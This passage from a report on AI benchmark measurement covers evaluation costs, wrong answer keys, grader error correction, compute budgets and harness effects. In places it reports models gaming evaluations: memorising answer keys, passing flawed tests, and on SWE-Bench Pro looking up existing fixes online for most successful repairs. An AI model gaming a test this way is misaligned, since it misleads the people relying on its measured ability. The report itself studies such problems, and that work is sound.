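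The same caution applies to skipping whole benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a new model's scores on many benchmarks from a few that the evaluator has already run. In a test on 27 models that used only data from before each model's release, the median error fell from 9.2% with one known score to 4.8% with five and 2.6% with ten. But the calculation counts known scores as predictions with zero error. If a model has 25 scores in the data, revealing ten automatically makes 40% of its errors zero, so the reported median understates the error on the scores that were actually predicted.

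### Expensive to test, soon cheap to use

Cottier (2025), in the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, points out that the cost of an evaluation depends on when it is run. Reasoning models do better the more computation they use, so thoroughly testing the best of them is expensive, perhaps millions of dollars a year. But the price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and score. At those rates, a task that costs $100 to run today would cost between 11 cents and about $11 in a year.

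An evaluator who waits a year can therefore run the same test for a ninth of the price or less, but by then many other people can afford to use the capability too. The size of the fall is uncertain, and Cottier doubts that the fastest rates will last. His figures follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, whereas Zhu's quality-adjusted index, which covers models in general, fell by only about a third to three fifths a year. Recent releases are still clearly getting cheaper, however. Claude Opus 5 matched Claude Fable 5 at a 26% lower cost per task in July 2026, about six weeks after Fable 5 came out, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026).

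### Who can still afford to test

A full set of repeated agent evaluations at $320,000 is 0.6% of the training bill for a company that spends $50 million to train a model, but it may be more than a university group's research budget for a year. Hugging Face estimates that comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, would cost more than $150,000, and notes that a single GAIA evaluation can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget. If only developers can afford precise measurements of abilities that are expensive to test, outsiders will have to accept more of the developers' results without checking them.

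Outside testing continues. Artificial Analysis tests leading models as they come out, sometimes before release with the developer's help. But outside testers also face obstacles besides money. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to put Claude Fable 5 through its verified evaluation because Anthropic's terms required Anthropic to retain the questions, and the foundation did not want to hand over its private test set.

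Evaluators would spend less on repeating each other's work if they shared detailed records of their runs. A developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may all pay to run the same model on the same benchmark, and each publish only a total score. Hugging Face argues that if each expensive run served two teams, the field would save more than from all methods of shortening tests combined. It gives no calculation to support this, and a new model has no records to reuse until somebody pays for the first runs. EvalEval, a coalition of researchers, has created a common format for the records and tools to convert existing ones.

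Kapoor and colleagues released all the logs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Ndzomga's study of shorter tests, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* and *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* all used data from the leaderboard, which would have cost each of them tens of thousands of dollars to produce. Full logs from a private benchmark would reveal its questions, but its developers could instead publish a list of which numbered tasks each model passed, which is enough for a paired comparison of two models.

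## Errors in answer keys and in grading

A shortened test aims to reproduce the full benchmark's score, so it also reproduces the effect of any wrong answers in the benchmark's key. Suppose a share e of the keys is wrong, and the grader marks correct answers to those tasks as failures. If a model can solve a share p of the tasks, and wrong keys are equally common among easy and hard tasks, its expected score is

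score = (1 − e)p.

If a fraction e of the answer keys is wrong, a flawless model scores 1 − e. At a 5% error rate, that is 95%, and models with true pass rates of 96% and 98% score 91.2% and 93.1%. Adding tasks with the same error rate would narrow the error bar around 91.2% but would not bring the score closer to 96%.

| True pass rate | Score with 5% of keys wrong | Share of recorded failures due to the key |
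|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 17% |
| 96% | 91.2% | 55% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 71% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 100% |

Faulty answer keys distort results more as models improve, because real failures become rarer while the faulty keys remain. When a model's true accuracy rises from 96% to 98%, its real failures halve, but its recorded failures fall only from 8.8% to 6.9%. The same effect appears in image benchmarks. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) counted an official answer as disputed if at most 3 of 10 annotators had given it. By that measure, 13% of all questions in the benchmark VQA v2 had disputed answers, compared with 53% of the questions that every model failed.

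An evaluator who knew the share of tasks with wrong answer keys, e, could correct a score by dividing it by 1 − e, but e is usually an estimate. If a check of 200 random tasks finds 10 wrong keys, the estimate of e is 5% with a standard error of 1.5 points, which alone makes the corrected score uncertain by about 1.6 points. Repairing the faulty tasks removes the error altogether but requires finding all of them.

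A model can exceed the ceiling only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key. To score 97% on this benchmark, it would have to match at least 40% of the key's errors. A model may make the same mistake as the question's writer when the mistake is an easy one, but so many matches would suggest that it had memorised the key.

### Audits of question benchmarks

The older benchmarks had many errors. Gema and colleagues re-annotated 5,700 questions for MMLU-Redux and estimated that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, the general-knowledge test, contain an error. *GSM8K-Platinum* (2025), a revision of a 1,319-question test of school mathematics, dropped 110 questions and corrected the answers to another 10.

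Researchers are still finding wrong answer keys in MMLU. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions and found 69 on which all 12 gave the same answer but it differed from the key. Expert review resolved 63 of these, and the key was wrong in every case. One question asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. The keyed answer is that both fall, while the models all answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same.

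Problems with answer keys are often ambiguities rather than wrong answers. *From Small to Large* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit 612 medical questions. Claude saw the question, the options and the key, but no other model's answer. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, re-examined the 136 questions Claude had flagged and upheld 125 of the flags. Sixty of the upheld flags were on the 445 questions where the leading models disagreed. Among those 60 questions, only four keys were wrong and two were outdated, while 15 questions had an equally defensible alternative and 39 were ambiguous or flawed. Clinicians had not yet reviewed the flags. An auditor who counts only wrong keys will therefore report a far lower error rate than one who also counts ambiguous questions.

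*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes the questions in Humanity's Last Exam as precise and unambiguous. But when Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had faculty members and graduate researchers audit questions in their own subfields, they kept only 116 of the exam's 202 text-only physics questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47.3% before the audit and 78.7% after it. Almost all of the increase came from removing questions, since the model passed the equivalent of about 96 questions before the audit and 91 after it.

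The method favours GPT-5.6-Sol, though, because the physicists examined only questions that it had failed on every attempt, to save expert time. Suppose 20 of 100 questions are ambiguous, and a model passes 10 of those and 60 of the 80 sound ones, for a score of 70%. Removing all the ambiguous questions raises its score to 75% (60 out of 80), but removing only the ambiguous ones it failed raises it to 78% (70 out of 90). The physicists also saw GPT-5.6-Sol's responses, which may have swayed close calls. However, Claude Fable 5's score rose by almost as much as GPT-5.6-Sol's, even though the physicists had not selected questions based on Claude Fable 5's failures.

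Ansari and colleagues have stronger evidence from CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 condensed matter theory problems. They repaired 29 questions, excluded only one, and used the same grader throughout. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. A typical repair added an assumption that the solution needed but the question had left out.

Humanity's Last Exam as a whole probably has a lower error rate than its physics questions. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on the exam with tools. If more than 26% of the keys were wrong, an honest solver could not have done so well. (Ambiguous questions put no such limit on the score, because a model can still pick the reading that the writer intended.)

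The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* includes it in the company's current index and lists the original exam as a legacy test. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond in October 2026. Cutting the exam from 2,500 questions to 1,000 raises the standard error of such a score from 0.9 to 1.5 points. But if 5% of answer keys are wrong, the errors lower such a score by more than 3 points, so the shorter exam is more accurate if it avoids even a modest share of them.

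FrontierMath also needed extensive corrections. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The share of problems with errors was about the same in the hardest tier (19 of 50) as in the rest (128 of 300). If the keys to a third of the problems had been wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored about 67%, far below the 94% that models had reached by September.

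### Faulty software and agent tasks

In software tasks, automated tests serve as the answer key. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 repair tasks, chiefly those that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", which the task description doesn't mention, so a working repair that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

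OpenAI found flaws in 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and did not audit another 362. If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which left little room to measure progress. But some models could pass the faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points, and other evidence showed that leading models had seen some of the solutions in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

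OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Yet the best score on the public tasks had reached 80.3%, above the 70% ceiling that would apply if every broken task were impossible to pass. Memorised solutions could explain some of the excess. A model may also guess an unstated requirement, and some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete repair passes.

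Undeserved passes can be very common in agent benchmarks. Hugging Face reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench. The grader compares the airline's final database with the correct one, which is unchanged when the agent should refuse the customer's request. There are 50 tasks, so an agent that scores 50% passes only six more than one that does nothing. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, jonathanpgabor found that a competition programming benchmark's public test cases differed from those of the original contest site and let some incorrect programs pass.

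### What it costs to find the errors

OpenAI's audits illustrate how much labour it takes to check a benchmark. To build SWE-bench Verified, three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, for a total of 5,097 reviews. At an assumed hour per review and $100 per hour, that is about $510,000, or about $1,000 for each of the 500 tasks kept. The later audit of 138 tasks took at least another 828 reviews, or about $83,000 at the same rates. At least 82 flawed tasks remained in the set despite these reviews.

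An automated filter first checked SWE-Bench Pro's task descriptions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task, which took 1,430 reviews instead of the 3,655 needed for the full set. The engineers judged 249 of the flagged tasks to be broken, while AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 to be broken. The engineers were more than twice as likely as the agents to report tests that checked too little. Since the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, the audit can't show how many faults the filter missed.

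Yue and Vance estimated how many wrong keys are missed by the simplest kind of filter, which flags a question when all the models contradict the key. Their comparison included 85 wrong keys that MMLU-Redux had already corrected. The filter, using 12 models, flagged only 34 of them and missed the other 60%, though the questions it flagged almost always did have wrong keys. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) warns that unanimous disagreement with the key may be less reliable evidence of an error on harder questions, where models can share a gap in their knowledge. It also reports a manual check of three questions from GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test. One had independent support for the key being wrong, one was ambiguous and one listed the same wrong option twice.

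AI reviewers that read the material closely are improving quickly. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested how many errors AI systems could find in policy research papers. On papers with a single error each, the best systems found about 30% of the errors eighteen months earlier, about 83% by February 2026 and 99% in July. The lowest price of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. Answer keys differ from research papers, and reviewing a very hard question requires solving it, but evaluators can now afford to have an AI reviewer check every task instead of only the ones that models fail, which would also catch faulty tasks that raise scores. Epoch AI has begun publishing such checks in its Benchmark Reviews, an auditing initiative meant to be a consistent source of information on benchmark quality (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

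### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Wrong keys, over-strict tests and lax tests all amount to a grader that makes mistakes. Two numbers describe such a grader. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If p is the true pass rate, then

observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity)(1 − p).

The wrong keys at the start of this section are the special case with a sensitivity of 1 − e and a specificity of 1. Solving for p gives

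p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose an AI grader passes 90% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 85% of wrong ones (its specificity). If it passes 70% of a model's answers, the true rate of correct answers is (0.70 + 0.85 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.55/0.75, or 73%. The two kinds of mistake mostly cancel out here, but for a weaker model with a true rate of 20%, the same grader would pass 30%.

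Dividing by 0.75 also multiplies the standard error by 1.33. On 500 tasks it rises from 2.0 to 2.7 points, even if the evaluator knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity exactly. If both were 0.60, the divisor would be 0.20 and the standard error would be five times the uncorrected one.

In practice the evaluator doesn't know them exactly. A grader's verdicts contain no information about its own mistakes, since an observed rate of 70% could equally come from a perfect grader and a model that passes 70%. Experts have to label a sample of answers, and the size of that sample limits the precision of the final result. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

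[variance of observed rate + p² × variance of sensitivity + (1 − p)² × variance of specificity] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)².

With 200 labelled answers, sensitivity is estimated from the roughly 147 that are correct and specificity from the roughly 53 that are wrong. Uncertainty in these estimates raises the standard error of the corrected rate on 500 tasks from 2.7 to 4.0 points. With unlimited tasks, it would still be 3.0 points.

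The 200 expert labels alone, without any AI grader, would give a standard error of 3.1 points, so the correction formula gets almost nothing from the AI grader's extra verdicts. A better way to combine the two is the one that worked for predicted benchmark scores in the previous section:

estimate = average AI verdict on all answers + average of (expert verdict − AI verdict) on the labelled sample.

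The table compares the methods for this grader, with unlimited AI verdicts and an assumed $50 per expert label.

| Expert labels | Cost | Standard error, experts alone | With the correction formula | With the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $2,500 | 6.3 points | 6.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 200 | $10,000 | 3.1 points | 3.0 points | 2.4 points |
| 800 | $40,000 | 1.6 points | 1.5 points | 1.2 points |

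With the combined estimate, unlimited AI verdicts help an evaluator who has 200 labels about as much as 150 extra labels would. A better grader would help more. The correction formula is still useful when there are no new labels and the grader's sensitivity and specificity come from earlier work, but it then depends on the grader making mistakes at the same rates on the new model's answers as it did in the earlier work.

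Rare failures are the hardest to grade accurately. Kaplan credits Feng and colleagues (2026) with a way to calibrate an imperfect AI judge so that it can help certify that a failure rate is below a set tolerance. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 1% of a model's answers are harmful, the judge flags 2.9% of all answers, and most of those flags are false alarms. An evaluator who believed the false alarm rate was 1% would calculate a harm rate of 2.1%, and one who believed it was 3% would calculate a harm rate of zero. To certify a harm rate below 1%, the evaluator would need to know the false alarm rate to within a fraction of a percentage point, which takes thousands of labelled harmless answers.

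### Whether more graders, or comparisons, remove the bias

Averaging the scores of several AI graders reduces the effect of their disagreements but not of their shared mistakes. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models scored about 1,000 short answers.

| Grader | Wrong passes | Wrong fails | Effect on the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
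| GPT | 77 | 77 | none |
| DeepSeek | 86 | 73 | about +1 point |
| Qianwen | 44 | 125 | about −8 points |
| All three combined | 53 | 103 | about −5 points |

The combined grader made 156 mistakes, two more than GPT alone, and all three models misgraded the same 89 answers. GPT's pass rate was right only because its wrong passes and wrong fails happened to balance on this set of answers.

Kaplan argues that grader bias matters less for comparisons, because a judge's blind spots cancel out if they are the same before and after a change to a model, unless the whole change falls within them. The formula supports this only in part. If sensitivity and specificity are constant, the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). The example grader would show a 4-point improvement as 3 points, which is in the right direction but takes more tasks to detect.

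Comparisons between models are riskier, because a grader may penalize one model's style of answer more than another's. PHYBench, one of the benchmarks in the physics audit, grades by how closely the text of an expression matches the reference. For the tension in a rope, GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6). The grader gave it no credit because the reference was written as √6P/18, which is the same quantity. Before the audit, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 46.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 39.5% and GPT-5.6-Sol with 26.5%. Ansari and colleagues then excluded 13 of the 100 questions and had an AI model judge whether answers were equivalent. All three models scored between 87% and 91%, with GPT-5.6-Sol nominally first, so almost all of Gemini's 20-point lead over it had come from the original grading method.

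GPT-5.6-Sol scored 32.3% on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, in Artificial Analysis's tests. When Ansari and colleagues gave it the unrepaired wording of 56 of the 70 problems, it scored 82.6%. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% on the full set. The gap is hard to trace because Ansari and colleagues had no access to the official solutions and used their own, so either the official key or the grading could be at fault. Artificial Analysis now uses a second version of CritPt.

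Stanford University (2025) warns that benchmark flaws can promote weaker models over better ones. How often this happens depends on whether the flaws affect all models alike. In the medical audit, removing the 125 faulty questions raised every model's score by two to three points and left the order of 12 models unchanged, apart from breaking one tie. The ambiguous questions in that audit had lowered all the models' scores by similar amounts, whereas the scores from PHYBench's grader depended on how each model wrote its algebra.

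### The price of better grading

AI judges recognize equivalent expressions far better than text matching does, but they still have edge cases. Scale AI uses OpenAI's o3-mini to grade Humanity's Last Exam and notes that a different judge or prompt could change some verdicts, such as whether a numerical answer is precise enough. It therefore asks evaluators to publish the judge and prompt they used.

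Grading with a stronger AI model can cost more than running the test. PaperBench, in which agents replicate machine-learning papers, has 8,316 grading criteria, or about 416 per paper. Grading one paper costs $66 with o3-mini and would cost about $830 with the stronger model o1, according to Hugging Face, compared with $400 in fees for the agent's attempt. A human expert who needed one minute per criterion would take about seven hours per paper and cost $700 at $100 an hour. For GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, OpenAI uses trained human reviewers to grade the results as a whole, which it calls "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary".

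## How the compute budget and test set-up change the score

Even with a correct answer key and a perfect grader, a model's score on a benchmark can vary with how much computation the evaluator allows for each task and with the software and hardware used to run the model. The compute limit matters more than it used to because current models can work on one hard problem for hours.

### A score is one point on a curve

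Let s(x) be the share of tasks a model passes when it can use at most x per task, where x is an amount of tokens, money or time. A published score is the value of s(x) at the limit the evaluator chose. The choice of limit hardly matters if the curve is flat there, but if the curve is still rising, the score is only a lower bound on what the model could do with a higher limit.

An evaluator can plot the whole curve of score against token budget from one set of long runs by recording how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. This takes no more compute than measuring the score at the largest budget alone. But METR notes in a July 2026 survey of capability metrics that an agent expecting to work for a week may plan differently from one expecting to work for a day. The early part of a long run may therefore understate what an agent would achieve if it knew its budget was small.

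The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured such curves on cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. If going from 1 to 2 million tokens adds 5 percentage points, the next 5 points take another 2 million tokens, and the 5 after that take another 4 million.

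### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended this work to other fields. They tested six models (three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI) on five benchmarks, with five runs per task in each of two conditions. They also used earlier AISI data on 71 short hacking challenges and on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Budgets ranged from 5 to 30 million tokens per run on the five main benchmarks and reached 100 million on The Last Ones.

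The harness summarised older parts of a long run so the model could continue. On the main benchmarks, the model could also submit up to 999 answers. In one condition the harness reported after each submission whether the answer was right, and in the other it reported only that the answer had been saved. The table gives the average gain over the budgets evaluators typically use.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
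|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their typical budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. The FrontierMath figure of 11.7 points is rough because it comes from 12 problems and equals about one and a half of them.

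On these curves, a run also counts as correct if any of its submissions was right, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it wasn't. Someone using a model on a question with no known answer couldn't give it that feedback. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks but not on SWE-Bench Pro.

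The score also depends on how the compute budget is divided. Splitting the full budget into ten shorter runs and counting a task as passed if any of them succeeded raised the average on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, it raised the average only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did worse than with one long run.

Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. To find out why, McFadyen and colleagues separated three kinds of improvement. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs for them. With newer models, reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis, reliability on all but HealthBench, and efficiency on only four. Many of a newer model's additional successes are on hard tasks that take a long time, so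 a small budget hides more of what it can do.

### Time horizons at 2.5 and 50 million tokens

The effect is larger for time horizons. AISI measures a model's time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. On AISI's short cyber tasks, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the leading models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

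AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that determine a long horizon. For models released over the past year, measured horizons also grew about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every four months at the smaller budget, they would double every two and a half months at the larger one.

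AISI nevertheless kept the 2.5-million limit for its regular series. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains that without the limit, success rates are so high that "time horizons become impossible to calculate". Even with the limit, Claude Mythos Preview passed all six of the suite's longest tasks on every attempt. The limit keeps the test hard enough to compare models over time, but it also makes scores understate what the models can do.

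The later 14-hour estimate comes from a penalised statistical fit, which can give a finite estimate even when a model passes nearly every task. But the longest task in the suite in May was 12 hours. Unless AISI has added longer ones, 14 hours is an extrapolation and much less certain than the finding that the horizon rose several-fold.

More tokens don't always help this much. When METR (2026) raised Claude Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens on METR's own tasks, which mostly involve software, the preliminary estimate of the model's time horizon barely changed.

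### Ways to summarise a curve

A curve is hard to put in a ranking, so evaluators reduce it to one number. METR's survey covers ten ways of doing this. Five use only the agent's results, and five also need results from people. One that needs both is the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person with the same money:

expenditure horizon = largest x for which s_agent(x) ≥ s_human(x).

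The table compares it with three metrics that use only the agent's results.

| Metric | What the evaluator must measure | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | One score per model at a shared limit | Always defined, but incomplete if scores are still rising |
| Score at plateau | The curve up to where more spending adds almost nothing | Undefined if the curve never flattens |
| Spending at fixed score | The curve up to a target score | Undefined for a model that never reaches the target |
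| Expenditure horizon | Agent and human curves in the same units | Undefined if agents lead at every budget, and unstable if the curves have similar slopes |

The choice of compute budget can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A scores 40% with $10 per task and plateaus at 42% with $1,000, while model B scores 30% with $10 and plateaus at 60% with $1,000. A is ahead at $10 but behind at the plateau. The cost of reaching 50% can be measured only for B, because A never scores that high.

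Plateaus are hard to establish when tasks are few. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat if the last doubling of the token budget adds less than 0.3 points, which is equivalent to less than 1 point per tenfold increase. With 12 FrontierMath problems and five runs of each, a single success during that doubling adds 1.7 points, so one lucky run is enough to make the curve count as still rising.

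METR (2026) estimated expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. Six AI models started from a record of about 86 seconds and tried to beat it. Each run had a budget of up to $10,000 for model fees and computing. METR estimated that a 1% speed-up costs about $2,500 in human labour, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind past records.

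The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The two models at $0, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR timed their solutions again. Training times vary by chance, so a curve that records the best result so far can show improvement that is only luck. METR therefore re-ran each promising solution more than 40 times.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

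| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR says the order of the models is roughly preserved, though the two swap places under the lowest assumption. The $14,400 figure is also more than METR spent on any one run, so it is extrapolated from the agent's curve. If agents become better than people at every budget, the metric will stop working. Evaluators could still report how many times as much a person would cost as an agent for the same score.

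### When a 1% success rate matters

For some uses, the cost of one success is more informative than the success rate. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, proposes measuring the expected cost per success in *When Success Rates Mislead*. This is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. If independent attempts cost c each and succeed with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average and so costs c/p. A model that succeeds 1% of the time at $1 per attempt costs about $100 per success, which many attackers could afford.

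In one of Irregular's real examples, a leading model exploited a misused encryption scheme in 1.7% of runs. At $3.81 per run, each success cost an average of $224.

Estimates of cost per success are imprecise when successes are rare. One success in 100 runs gives a 95% Wilson interval for the success rate of about 0.2% to 5.4%, so at $1 per run, the cost per success could be anywhere from about $18 to $565. With no successes, the cost per success is undefined, but the evaluator can set a lower bound. After 100 failures, the success rate is probably below 3%, so a success probably costs at least $33, a third of the $100 spent. Irregular asks evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up, since a task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2.

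The budget per run also affects the cost per success. AISI and Irregular found that this cost first fell as they raised the limit, because more runs had time to succeed, then rose because the extra tokens went to runs that had already gone wrong. The lowest cost per success is the relevant figure for an attacker who can retry freely. It is less relevant if a failed attempt alerts the defender or closes the way in.

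### How much the harness matters

Studies seem to disagree about how much the harness changes scores. Epoch AI found that switching harnesses on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites larger gaps from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with a harness built for software repair and 34% with a general-purpose one.

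Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models in three widely used coding harnesses. Unlike earlier comparisons, theirs included a control in which they ran the same harness again. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the result of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, and rerunning the same harness also changed 13%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points between harnesses in eight of twelve comparisons.

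*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes 2.7% of the variance in results to the model and 0.3% to the harness. Variance is a squared quantity, so the typical harness effect is about a third as large as the typical model effect. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates, across many benchmarks, a gap of about 45 points between the best and worst models and about 9 points between the best and worst harnesses. The harness matters much less than the model when the models differ widely, but a 9-point difference could easily change the ranking of models of similar strength.

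Many of the largest gaps probably arise because the harness suits the task badly or the evaluator connected it badly. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73% with a full one. Other gaps are partly noise. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score on τ-bench by 27 points, but that was only 4 of 15 tasks, and the noise from using single runs was about half as large as that change.

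Some harness effects are real but apply only to particular models. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 70% in OpenAI's Codex, while GLM-5.1's score stayed within 1 point across four harnesses. Liu and Han found that OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses with one model and 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with another. Giving every model the same harness may therefore still favour some models. Rankings sometimes stay the same when the harness changes, as in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), where three models kept the same order in three harness settings on 36 long research tasks.

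The harness also affects how quickly a model uses up its budget. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. A tight token limit would stop more runs early in the second harness, so that harness might look worse only because it needs a larger budget.

Internet access can affect the score more than any of these factors. Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models, found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful repairs on SWE-Bench Pro came from looking up the existing fix. When Cursor restricted internet access and hid the programs' edit history, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

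### Prompts, providers and hardware

Prompts now make little difference on simple question sets. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond and got scores from 74% to 80%, a range that chance alone could produce with 198 questions.

The connection to the model can affect the score much more. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own programming interface and the standard one. When Epoch AI ran open models through different providers, some cut answers short or rejected requests when busy. One provider never received the setting for reasoning effort, so gpt-oss scored the same there at all three levels. In this comparison, Epoch AI counted technical errors as failures instead of rerunning the affected tasks as it normally does, so some of the gaps between providers depend on that choice.

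An agent's score can also depend on the memory and processors of the computer it runs on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that ran the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources. The model scored 6 points higher with no resource limit than under the strictest set-up, which gave each task exactly the recommended resources and killed any run that exceeded them.

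Raising the memory limit to three times the recommendation cut crashes from 5.8% to 2.1% of runs but didn't measurably raise the score, since most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Raising it further cut crashes by only 1.6 percentage points but raised the score by almost 4, because the agent could now use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing large software libraries, which fails under a tight limit, while others write the mathematics from scratch. The memory limit can therefore affect which model does better, even if it is the same for all of them.

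Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.5 points. Time limits can matter too. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they did not measure this effect.

### Why ordinary error bars miss these effects

A set-up effect is a systematic error that stays the same throughout a test, so the usual error bars don't include it and more data cannot reduce it. Comparing two models task by task cancels the error only if both models used the same set-up and it affects them equally.

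Suppose two developers each report a score with a standard error of 1 point, and differences between their set-ups typically shift a score by 2 points. Based on the published error bars, the gap between the models has a standard error of √(1² + 1²), or 1.4 points, so a 3-point lead looks statistically significant. Including the set-up effects raises the standard error to √(1² + 1² + 2² + 2²), or 3.2 points, which is larger than the lead. Even with unlimited tasks and runs, the standard error would still be 2.8 points.

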